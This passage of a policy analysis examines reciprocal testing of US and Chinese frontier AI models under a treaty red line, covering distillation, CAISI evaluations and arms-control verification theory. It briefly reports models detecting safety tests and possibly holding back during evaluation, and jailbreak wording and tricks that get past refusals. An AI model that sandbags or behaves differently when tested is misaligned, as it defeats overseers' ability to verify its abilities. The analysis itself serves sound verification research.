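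A model's step-by-step reasoning is its most valuable output for a distiller, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. American developers try to keep that reasoning hidden, and OpenAI says it disrupted an extraction effort linked in part to people associated with Moonshot. But a foreign inspector would have a legitimate use for the reasoning, because it can show whether a model failed because it lacked an ability, because the software interfered, or because it was holding back. Access that makes a low score more believable is therefore also more useful to a distiller.

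The usual defences against distillation would also make a test unreliable. The three agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can limit the depth of reasoning, or switch a suspected distiller to a weaker model without notice. An inspector who received such answers would record a low score and be unable to tell why. A Chinese team that had read the advisory would have good reason to distrust any reassuring result from an American model running on American machines.

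### Weights, design and safeguards

The owner would lose the most if the rival copied the weights, because the rival would then have the whole model. The rival could fine-tune the model on the owner's machines without receiving a copy, but this would bring foreign staff closer to the weights. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing may require privileged access to models and the systems around them, and that a partner could compromise either.

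Stealing a model still wouldn't put the following state in the lead. Its engineers would have the model without the experience of building it, and they would need chips to run it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Companies with so much less computing power could run fewer copies of the same model and would struggle to train its successor.

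The weights also provide the clearest support for the third premise. China would give up almost nothing by granting the United States access to weights that Chinese companies have already published, whereas the owner of a closed American model could lose its whole lead in that model by granting the same access. This imbalance comes from publishing policy as much as from strength. China would face a similar risk if it granted access to the weights of an unreleased model, though it would have less of a lead to lose.

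Leaks about design are subtler. Someone who can only query a model can measure how fast it answers and how much text it needs to solve a problem. Someone who can fine-tune it can see how readily it learns. Someone with the weights can see its size and structure, though not the training data or the failed experiments behind it. Even a rough figure for running costs can be useful, because a developer who learns that a rival runs an equally good model for a tenth of the price knows that a cheaper design exists and is worth looking for.

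Repeated tests would reveal patterns in a laboratory's work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines agreements that monitor the computing power used for training, and argues that a series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Chip availability and outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. In model testing, a rival that tested each new model before release would learn the laboratory's schedule directly. Daley also points out that a state can store what it collects and analyse it later with better tools, so this loss may grow after testing ends.

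An inspector who queries the public version of a model may discover wording that gets past its refusals, and nothing obliges a rival government to report the discovery. If the owner supplies a version without safeguards, the inspector learns much less about how to defeat them. Deeper access can therefore prevent this loss, but it also makes distillation easier. Unlike distillation, knowing how to misuse an American service does not necessarily make a rival better at building models, and the harm ends when the owner finds and fixes the weakness.

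### What the testers give away

Sending a team to test a rival's model also carries risks. If the model runs on the owner's machines, the owner can record everything the visitors type, including their test tasks. Questions about one type of power-station controller would suggest that the visitors' government worries about attacks on that equipment, or is planning some. Bucknall and colleagues note that a serious study of AI-enabled attacks on a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would show a rival. They add that a good test of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Early prototypes suggest that testers can keep such data private in a secure environment, but both states would have to trust that environment.

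The owner can also copy the visitors' elicitation methods and use them on its own models. If a log had shown the two settings behind OpenAI's improvement on the puzzle games, a competent engineer could probably have copied them within days.

These losses fall on the state that sends the better testers, which may not be the state with the stronger models. If the leading state is ahead in both respects, it loses both when it opens its model and when its team works abroad. If the following state tests better, the leading state bears only the first loss and the following state bears the second. The third premise covers only the loss from opening a model, so it overstates how one-sided the bargain is when the following state tests better.

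The testing government could protect its methods by having its team use only published ones, but this would leave a larger elicitation gap. It could also insist on a copy of the weights and test at home, where the owner would see neither the tasks nor the methods. A copy of the weights is therefore the safest form of access for the tester but the most damaging for the owner to give. Limits on access can ease this conflict but don't remove it.

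### Counting the loss in months

Several of these losses can be measured in months of lead. Suppose the leading state's team reveals a way of managing a model's memory during long tasks, and the following state would have found it alone in two months. The leading state then loses at most two months of its lead on that component. It loses less if someone was about to publish the method, or if new models will soon make it useless. If *d* is the number of months the following state would need to discover the method, *p* the number until publication and *u* the number until the method stops being useful, the loss is at most the smallest of *d*, *p* and *u*.

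If the leading state loses a two-month advantage in one component, its overall lead may not shrink at all. As an illustration, the following state might need six months to obtain enough computing power for a matching model, three months to prepare training data and two months to improve its software. If it does all three at once, it catches up in six months, and getting the leading state's software doesn't help because it must still wait for the computing power. If it has to do them one after another, it needs eleven months, or nine if it gets the software.

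Recent reports suggest that a shortage of computing power often delays Chinese developers, and a capability test does not give them any chips. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times, a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from about six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

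The same report contains the closest thing to a public estimate of how much time distillation saves. Z.AI had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so when the report appeared on 26 November. One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation. The company had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, before new US chip rules threatened a longer delay. On that account, the safeguards caused part of a delay of one or two months. The evidence is weak because it comes from an anonymous source and the safeguards blocked only some of the distillation. Still, if losing part of a commercial-scale supply of answers delays a developer by weeks, the answers from a single test probably wouldn't save it many months.

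A state that reveals which of its power stations it considers vulnerable loses security but none of its lead in AI, so losses like this can't be measured in months of lead. The value of a month's lead in technology also varies. Daley suggests that a leading state that expects its advantage to become lasting and decisive would have no incentive to accept monitoring. Such a state might consider even a two-week loss intolerable.

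### What a test adds to existing access

Chinese developers already query American models in enormous numbers. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation. By being tested, the leading state loses only what its rival couldn't already learn this way, which must be close to nothing when the test consists of ordinary queries to a released model.

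That objection is much weaker for the access that a serious test would need. Inspectors would want to examine models before release and with safeguards off, which no reseller offers. Their results would concentrate on cyberattack, biology or whatever else the red line covers, and each successful answer would be a worked example of the ability that the agreement is meant to limit. Existing access may also shrink. The Business Times' sources say that Moonshot finds it increasingly hard to get data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and has turned to Google's and Meta's instead. As American companies get better at blocking distillation, an official testing channel becomes more valuable to a distiller, so the leading state loses more by opening one.

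A bounded test would at least produce far fewer answers than commercial use. The British test of cyber skills described earlier had 70 tasks with five attempts at each, or 350 attempts in all. If each attempt took 200 exchanges (an illustrative figure), the test would produce 70,000 exchanges, less than half of one per cent of the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February.

The difference is smaller when counted in tokens. The British limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt would allow up to 875 million in all, while the US agencies accuse six companies of taking "billions" over almost two years. Actual use would be lower because many attempts end early, and much of the total may be text the model reads rather than writes. But modern tests of long tasks are not small by the standards of distillation, and any extra computation that helps close the elicitation gap also adds to the material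 a rival could keep.

A few thousand answers can also be worth training on. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and using these to train an Alibaba model further. The case, which the Reuters review includes, does not show how much of o1's ability carried over. Limiting the number of answers would considerably reduce the loss from distillation, but it would do little to protect secrets that a tester can learn from one answer, such as a phrase that defeats a safeguard.

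These points make the third premise fairly strong for tests of unreleased models without safeguards, and stronger still when testers receive closed weights. But brief tests of released models through the ordinary service would give the rival little that it cannot already get.

The following state also has a reason to avoid testing, because it could reveal how weak the state is. Britain had a similar fear about inspections between the world wars. China might not want outsiders to test a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. An American team that tested such a model before its release would get early evidence of how well US chip controls were working, and Washington could tighten them where they hurt most. China might lose more from that result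 than from any leak of technology.

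## What each state would learn from testing the other

The fourth premise, that mutual access teaches the leading state less, is mostly right about technology, because engineers who already work with the stronger model can learn little from a weaker one's answers. How much a state learns about its rival's compliance depends more on its testers' skill, so a leading state with good testers could still learn a lot.

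The trailing state could have the opposite experience. A Chinese team that watched a stronger American model break into a test network would see how it planned the attack, which tools it used and how it recovered from mistakes. A developer could use all of that, even without distillation. But the same team might miss a break-in the model was capable of if the team's testing software limited what the model could do.

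Even on technology, the premise has exceptions, because a weaker model may be cheaper to run. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. American engineers might well want to know how DeepSeek made its model cheaper to run, but they can already study the model's design because DeepSeek publishes the weights.

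### Testing Chinese models without permission

Open weights also allow compliance testing without an agreement. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Five of its evaluations, listed newest first, show what it can learn this way.

| Published | Chinese models | What CAISI tested | Result against American models |
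|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber only, jointly with AISI | Took full control of the target in 0 of 41 tasks, against an average of 20 for the strongest models |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, safeguards and resistance to hijacking | About level overall with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier |
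| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight benchmarks in four fields, plus censorship | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on long cyber and software tasks |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship | Best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks |

The Kimi K3 evaluation shows both what this kind of testing can reveal and what limits it. UK AISI and CAISI published their results a week after the model's release, before Moonshot published the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. In the simulated network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

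However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If a red line had forbidden models from doing that unaided, two foreign governments would have caught a violation without needing China's consent. The network was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company. American models would have crossed the same line, and the best completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

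CAISI's testers had GLM-5.2's weights from the start. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), they downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. Because they did not use Z.ai's service, the company could not record their tasks or alter the model's answers during the test. CAISI published the report 22 days after Z.ai released the model.

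CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, to make sure no configuration error was lowering the model's performance. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends; scores were 5–10% lower without it. A developer has good reason to publish such advice if it wants customers, but might withhold it if it is trying to stay below a red line.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the refusals Z.ai had trained into it, although open weights allow outsiders to remove them. This probably made little difference on cyber tasks, since the model refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in the safeguards test. For biology, CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The evaluation is therefore fairly good evidence about whether GLM-5.2 crosses a red line on cyberattack,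 but almost no evidence about whether it crosses one on biological weapons.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that results can depend heavily on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about eight months behind. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them used tasks withheld from the public. On one of those two, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Commercial developers want their models to look strong, but under a treaty they might prefer them to look weak, which would be another reason not to rely on an owner's choice of tests.

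CAISI also faces the problem of models that behave differently under test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports research that found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them.

Much of the earlier work had little to do with red lines. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, and on one cyber benchmark both scored 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5. It also found that Kimi's answers followed Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, while the American models answered 8%. These results can help a company choose a model, but they don't show how dangerous the model's abilities are.

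According to NIST, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called that evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that an office with this mandate would be a neutral inspector, even if its methods were careful.

### What public weights leave out

A developer may publish a weaker model than the one it has. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The company removed cybersecurity material from both stages of training for the open-weight version. On Moonshot's own test, which uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and other common software, the original model solved 90.5% of the tasks and the open-weight version solved 81.0%, according to kv.by's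 Russian-language report, *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

If the red line on that test were 85%, American testers who downloaded the weights would find that the public model complied, even though Moonshot had another that did not. Moonshot disclosed the difference and had a sensible reason for it, since it did not want a public model to help attackers. A developer with something to hide could do the same without disclosing it.

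Public tests also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, released in July, solved 33.3% of the tasks on the same Moonshot test. An evaluation that summer would have placed Moonshot's best public model far below a level that its successor came close to three months later. These are Moonshot's own figures, and an outside test might show a smaller improvement.

Public weights reveal even less about military use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Its report has an annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. If an army trained a public model further on its own data and connected it to its own hacking tools, a team that tested only the public version could miss what the combined system could do.

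Chinese developers also publish little about their own tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026 and found a published safety result for only 31, or 3.6%. Only nine had such results by the time of launch, according to the Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered cyberattack, biology and loss of control together. The companies may have run such tests privately, in which case an American team could learn a lot from the records.

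Qian finds that some Americans still suspect China of having a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. Unlike more tests of published models, tests of China's unreleased models could address that suspicion, provided that the Americans believed China had shown them its best models.

The supply of free models to test isn't guaranteed either. According to Inc. Russia, China has required registration for exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models, since 16 October 2026. The rule does not apply to weights already public, and it did not stop Moonshot from offering Kimi K3.1 Pro for download on Hugging Face. But if Beijing used the rule to block exports of strong models, the United States would have much more to gain from an agreement on access.

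### What Chinese testers can reach

Chinese testers have far less access, because they can query the best American models only through the public service, with its safeguards on. CAISI, by contrast, measured the same models' cyber abilities with the developers' outer filters off. Defences against distillation also make testing harder, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026.

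But American organisations publish more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have released safety reports for some of their major models, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models include American scores for comparison. With its outer filters off, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, the test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. ExploitBench is public, so a Chinese team could run it on the public version of an American model and compare the result with CAISI's. The difference would roughly show how much of the model's ability the filters hide.

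Published scores could prove a breach. If the agreed limit on ExploitBench were 50%, CAISI's own figure would show that Mythos Preview had exceeded it, and China would not need access to the model to find out. A published score of 45% would be much less convincing to Beijing as evidence of compliance, because Americans had chosen the software and run the test.

### How much a clean result would change

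Probabilities make it possible to compare what the two states learn about compliance. Suppose the following state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a model over the red line, and its test detects half of such breaches. Assume too that there are no false alarms, so a compliant model always passes. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

In 100 such cases, 30 would involve a breach. The test would find 15 of them and miss 15, and the 70 compliant models would pass. Of the 85 clean results, 15 would be missed breaches, so a clean result lowers the following state's estimate of the chance of a breach from 30% to 17.6%.

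The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. If *p* is the chance of a breach before the test and *d* is the share of breaches that the test detects, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*). A leading state that also starts at 30% but detects 90% of breaches would be at 4.1% after a clean result. If tests of public weights had already brought its estimate to 10%, a clean result would lower it to 1.1%.

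| Testing state | Chance of a breach before the test | Share of breaches detected | Chance after a clean result | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following state | 30% | 50% | 17.6% | 12.4 points |
| Leading state, no earlier tests | 30% | 90% | 4.1% | 25.9 points |
| Leading state, after testing public weights | 10% | 90% | 1.1% | 8.9 points |

Without earlier tests, the leading state learns about twice as much as the following state. If the leading state has already tested public weights, it has less left to learn. With these detection rates, the two states' estimates fall by the same amount when the leading state's estimate starts at about 14%, so the fourth premise holds if testing public weights has already brought that estimate below 14%.

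A government also cares whether the fall is large enough to change its decision. Suppose each state will rely on the agreement only if it thinks the chance of a breach is below 5%. The leading state's test lowers its estimate from 10% to 1.1%, so it can now rely on the agreement. The following state learns more by one measure, because its estimate falls further, but the estimate is still 17.6%, which is too high for it to rely on its rival.

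Real tests would also produce some false alarms. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench on 8 July, and at 24% in the joint report with AISI two weeks later. With a red line at 23%, the model would have passed the first test and failed the second. A reported breach would therefore not be certain proof, and governments would probably want a repeat test before making an accusation.

The 8.9-point figure depends on two further assumptions, one of which is that the official test would catch nine in ten of the breaches that the earlier tests missed. If the same team ran both tests and had missed a breach in the public weights because it lacked some technique, it would probably miss the breach again and learn very little from a second clean result.

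The other assumption is that testing public weights can reveal most breaches. Suppose instead that the 30% consists of a 10% chance of a breach in a published model and a 20% chance of one only in an unreleased model. A clean result from public tests that detect 90% of the first kind and none of the second would lower the leading state's estimate only to 23.1%. If an agreement then opened the unreleased model to the same team, another clean result would lower the estimate to 4.1%, a fall of 19 points, compared with 12.4 for the following state.

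This result depends on the leading state having the better testers. If the detection rates were reversed, public tests would lower the leading state's estimate from 30% to 26.3%, and a clean test of the unreleased model would lower it to 17.6%, a further drop of less than 9 points. The following state, now detecting 90% of breaches, would lower its estimate by almost 26 points.

The fourth premise is therefore usually true as a claim about technology. It is also true about compliance when an agreement covers only models that the leading state can already download and test well, or when the following state has much better testers. But it is probably false about compliance under the agreement Washington would have most reason to want, in which capable American testers would examine unreleased Chinese models.

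## When a testing agreement is possible at all

A state that opens its models to a rival's testers wants to reveal as little as possible, while the testers want to see enough to trust the result. An agreement needs a level of access that satisfies both. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains when such a level exists for weapons, and much of its reasoning also applies to AI.

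Arming is expensive, and two rivals would usually save money by agreeing in advance on the outcome that an arms race would produce anyway, yet such agreements are scarce. Coe and Vaynman find the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could end that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. States refuse because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that shows compliance may also give the inspectors' government information it could use against the inspected state in a war or an arms race.

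### A minimum and a maximum for openness

In the model, state B may secretly arm, and state A monitors B. In each round, A either offers B a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly step, such as going to war or building weapons of its own. B decides whether to admit A's monitors and whether to try to arm. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm, and A gives B a better settlement in return than B would otherwise get.

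A deal that relies on B's openness is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter B from cheating is no higher than the maximum B can safely allow. If A would rarely notice cheating, B can take the reward and arm anyway. If the monitors learn too much, A may do better by exploiting B's exposure than by keeping its promise, and B can foresee this. Suppose B will cheat unless A has at least a 40% chance of noticing each attempt, but any openness that gives A more than a 30% chance leaves B dangerously exposed. Then no level of openness makes the deal possible.

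### The model in symbols

A superscript A or B marks whose payoff a symbol describes.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the future, below 1: a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Value of the whole dispute over all rounds, if each round is worth 1 |
| k | What B pays for one attempt to arm |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| τ_c, τ_o | Chance that A's monitoring reveals an attempt when B is closed to monitors (c) or open to them (o) |
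| W_c, W_o | What a state gets from conflict while B is unarmed and closed, or unarmed and open |
| W_n | What a state gets from conflict once B is newly armed |
| V_c | What a state can expect without a deal |
| V_p | What a state can expect after A catches B cheating |
| S | What the deal saves: 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B |

Under Proposition 1, without a deal, B stays closed and arms itself, and A may respond by going to war or by arming itself too. Either way, the two states waste resources that a deal could save.

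Proposition 2 covers a closed deal, in which B admits no monitors and A relies on its own intelligence. Such a deal exists if and only if

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

where V_p equals V_c for both states. The right side is B's temptation, the expected gain from arming minus its cost. On the left, S is the most that A can offer for good behaviour, and the term in square brackets is the chance that B loses it by cheating. B loses it if the attempt succeeds, because A then finds out at once, or if the attempt fails and A notices. Corollary 1 follows: a closed deal will occur if and only if A's own monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat.

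Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10. An attempt to arm uses up 0.19 of B's payoff and succeeds one time in ten, and an armed B would get 8. Without a deal, A expects 6 and B expects 3, and B's arming uses up the remaining 1. S is therefore 1, and the inequality becomes 0.9(0.1 + 0.9τ_c) ≥ 0.26, so A needs at least a 21% chance of noticing an attempt.

If A's own intelligence falls short of that, B can admit monitors. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for this open deal. The first is the same inequality with τ_o in place of τ_c. V_p changes too if A would rather attack an exposed B than return to life without a deal: when W_o^A is greater than V_c^A, V_p becomes W_o for both states. The second condition is

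1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 stands for the current round. δW_o^A is what A could get by attacking while B is exposed, and the remaining terms are what B could get by expelling the monitors and then arming. If these add up to more than the dispute is worth, no settlement can give both states enough to stay in the deal. In the example, the condition fails once W_o^A rises above about 6.7. If A would get 4 from conflict with a closed B, monitoring can raise that payoff by about 2.7 before the deal becomes unsafe.

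Under Corollary 2, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing useful in a conflict, even when detection is imperfect. Corollary 3 covers the case in which monitoring does reveal something useful and A's own intelligence is too weak for a closed deal. An open deal then exists if and only if the minimum openness (the lowest detection chance that deters B) is no higher than the maximum (the highest τ_o at which the second condition still holds).

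### Two states that could both cheat

In reciprocal testing, each state owns a model and tests the other's. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* models a two-sided case in which both states can arm and each has its own level of openness. Let V′ be the least a deal must give a state to keep it from breaking the deal in the way that would benefit it most. Under Proposition 6, a deal with both states open exists if and only if V′_A + V′_B ≤ 1/(1 − δ). By Corollary 6, a deal exists if the trade-off is mild enough for both states, and none exists if it is too severe for either. The two states do not have to be equally open.

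The two cases below extend Coe and Vaynman's model to a leading and a following state in AI, an application they do not make themselves. The numbers are illustrative. Openness is the chance that a programme of tests catches a breach. In both cases the two states test equally well, so the same access produces the same openness.

| | Leading state: minimum and maximum | Following state: minimum and maximum | Result |
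|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.30 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.80 | No common level works, but 0.40 for the leading state and 0.65 for the following state would |
| Case B | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.80 | No level works for the leading state |

In Case A, the leading state has a low maximum because it has more to expose. The trailing state may have a high minimum because a secret breach would help it catch up, so it is more tempted to cheat. A common level of 0.50 would expose the leading state too much and still not deter its rival, but both states would be content with unequal terms.

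In Case B, unequal terms alone can't help, whether they ask more or less of the following state. At 0.50 the leading state is safe but could cheat with too little risk, and at 0.60 the following state has enough assurance but the leading state is too exposed. The two governments would have to change the limits, perhaps by choosing a red line that is less tempting to cross or a test that reveals less for the same assurance. Side payments might also help if the maximum reflects a loss that the following state can compensate for.

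Unequal testing skill can turn Case A into something like Case B. Suppose the following state's team gets only 60% as much detection from the same access. To reach the leading state's minimum of 0.30, it would need the access that gives an equally skilled team 0.50, and the leading state can't accept that much access. Because its rival tests badly, the leading state then loses an agreement it wanted. It might gain by training the rival's testers, but a better team would probably also learn more about its technology.

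Fixed ranges are a simplification. In the appendix's model, the more one state reveals, the more its rival could gain by refusing further testing of its own models and exploiting what it has learned. Greater openness by the following state could therefore make it harder to keep the leading state in the agreement.

### States that feared inspectors

Coe and Vaynman test their theory against the records of past negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Conscription could fill an army quickly, and a factory that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers, so any limit needed inspectors. Inspections were workable in principle, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and Britain and France thought the supervision effective.

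France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused to accept them on its own territory. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", a risk that Britain could accept only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers worried especially about France, which relied on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. If inspectors showed how little equipment Britain had, the French might stop believing that promise. American officials had the more familiar worry that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

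The British example suggests that the stronger state may not always have the lower maximum. If a state that is behind in AI has a low maximum because it fears exposing its weakness, offering it easier terms than the leading state gets might matter more than you would expect given how few secrets it has.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. It had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If a state turns away AI testers, its rival likewise can't tell from the refusal alone whether the state is hiding a breach or protecting something else.

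### What satellites changed

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. Washington asked for extensive inspections and Moscow refused. American officials privately had doubts too, because inspectors might learn about US warheads. The talks failed, yet in 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, a similar agreement without inspectors. (Coe and Vaynman's appendix dates it to 1979, the year of SALT II.)

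By the time of SALT I, satellites could reliably detect missile silos but not the missiles inside, so the agreement limited silos and submarines. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better unilateral monitoring had made a closed deal possible, as Corollary 1 predicts.

Other explanations are also plausible. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) puts more weight on changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the larger space rockets flew from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. A state that is behind in AI could likewise reject a limit that preserved its rival's lead, no matter how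 safe the inspections were.

Published weights now give American testers some of the independent access that satellites gave arms control monitors, so the United States might be able to monitor a red line on published models by itself. China has much less access to the best American models. Under Proposition 5 in the appendix, a mutual closed deal is possible only if the savings cover both states' temptations to cheat, and a temptation counts for more when the rival is less likely to detect cheating. Good American monitoring of China would therefore not be enough if Chinese monitoring of the United States remained poor.

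The two governments could copy SALT I and limit only what each can observe. But such a limit would leave out unreleased models.

### How Washington changed its demands for missile inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of them were on launchers that could move at night and escape satellites, so an agreement needed inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the first round of talks failed partly because both sides thought inspections would reveal too much. In the second round, they found safer ways to inspect and came to see the risk as mild.

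One Soviet factory made the SS-25 missile, which the treaty would allow but which had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. American engineers developed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the missile's second stage inside its closed canister. Inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without learning much else about it.

Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections for a different reason. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorganisation. Exposing these would embarrass the army but hardly alter the balance of power. Overcoming the fear of embarrassment required no new technology.

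Coe and Vaynman place Washington's demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections in the first round of the INF negotiations, but contemporary sources suggest that the detailed demand came in the second. The first round ended when the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988). The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, dates the proposal to March 1987. In the same month, NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact* reported that the United States had proposed inspections and a "permanent presence" at key installations. Time later described demands for inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice.

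The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting verification. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered US Secretary of State George Shultz even deeper verification in April 1987 than the Americans were prepared for. The chief Soviet negotiator later pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while his side would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think some Soviet offers were probably bluffs.

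In August, Washington reduced its demands. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that the new plan dropped permanent inspectors at missile factories and allowed far fewer surprise inspections. Some officials said the old plan would have let Moscow spy on Western facilities unrelated to the treaty. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the Soviets might use verification to acquire American technology.

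Gorbachev accepted a total ban in place of a limit of 100 warheads on each side. A month later, the State Department denied that it had softened its position. A spokeswoman said that a total ban left fewer opportunities to cheat, and that factory inspectors were no longer necessary because the factories would have to be dismantled.

Washington narrowed its demands after Moscow had accepted them, but it may have had both reasons for doing so. Concern about espionage was certainly one. The CIA had recommended doing without on-site inspections, and people in the internal debate nicknamed the original plan "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. In November the United States was still trying to exclude some of its own sites. The total ban did make cheating easier to detect, but the argument about factories was too simple, because the SS-25 stayed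 in production and the final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one factory on each side.

A government's demand for access is poor evidence of what it would grant in return. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that Washington, expecting Moscow to refuse, sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself. If American negotiators asked to test unreleased Chinese models, Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether Washington would open its own laboratories in the same way.

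The INF Treaty also shows that states can agree to unequal sacrifices. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, a copy of an official message on the treaty, describes the starting points as "markedly asymmetrical". But both sides ended with zero such missiles, which is easier to define and check than a test score.

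Safer inspections may not fully explain the agreement either. Vaynman (2026) argues that leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible, because states that expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise seems to fit that pattern.

### When the leading state expects to stay ahead

In Daley's view, a leading state that expects a lasting, decisive advantage would have no reason to accept monitoring. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, so that neither surprises the other. This could appeal to both if they expected development to continue and did not expect a small, temporary lead to become permanent. But if one expected a decisive lead, warning its rival would weaken that advantage, and only the state behind would welcome the warning.

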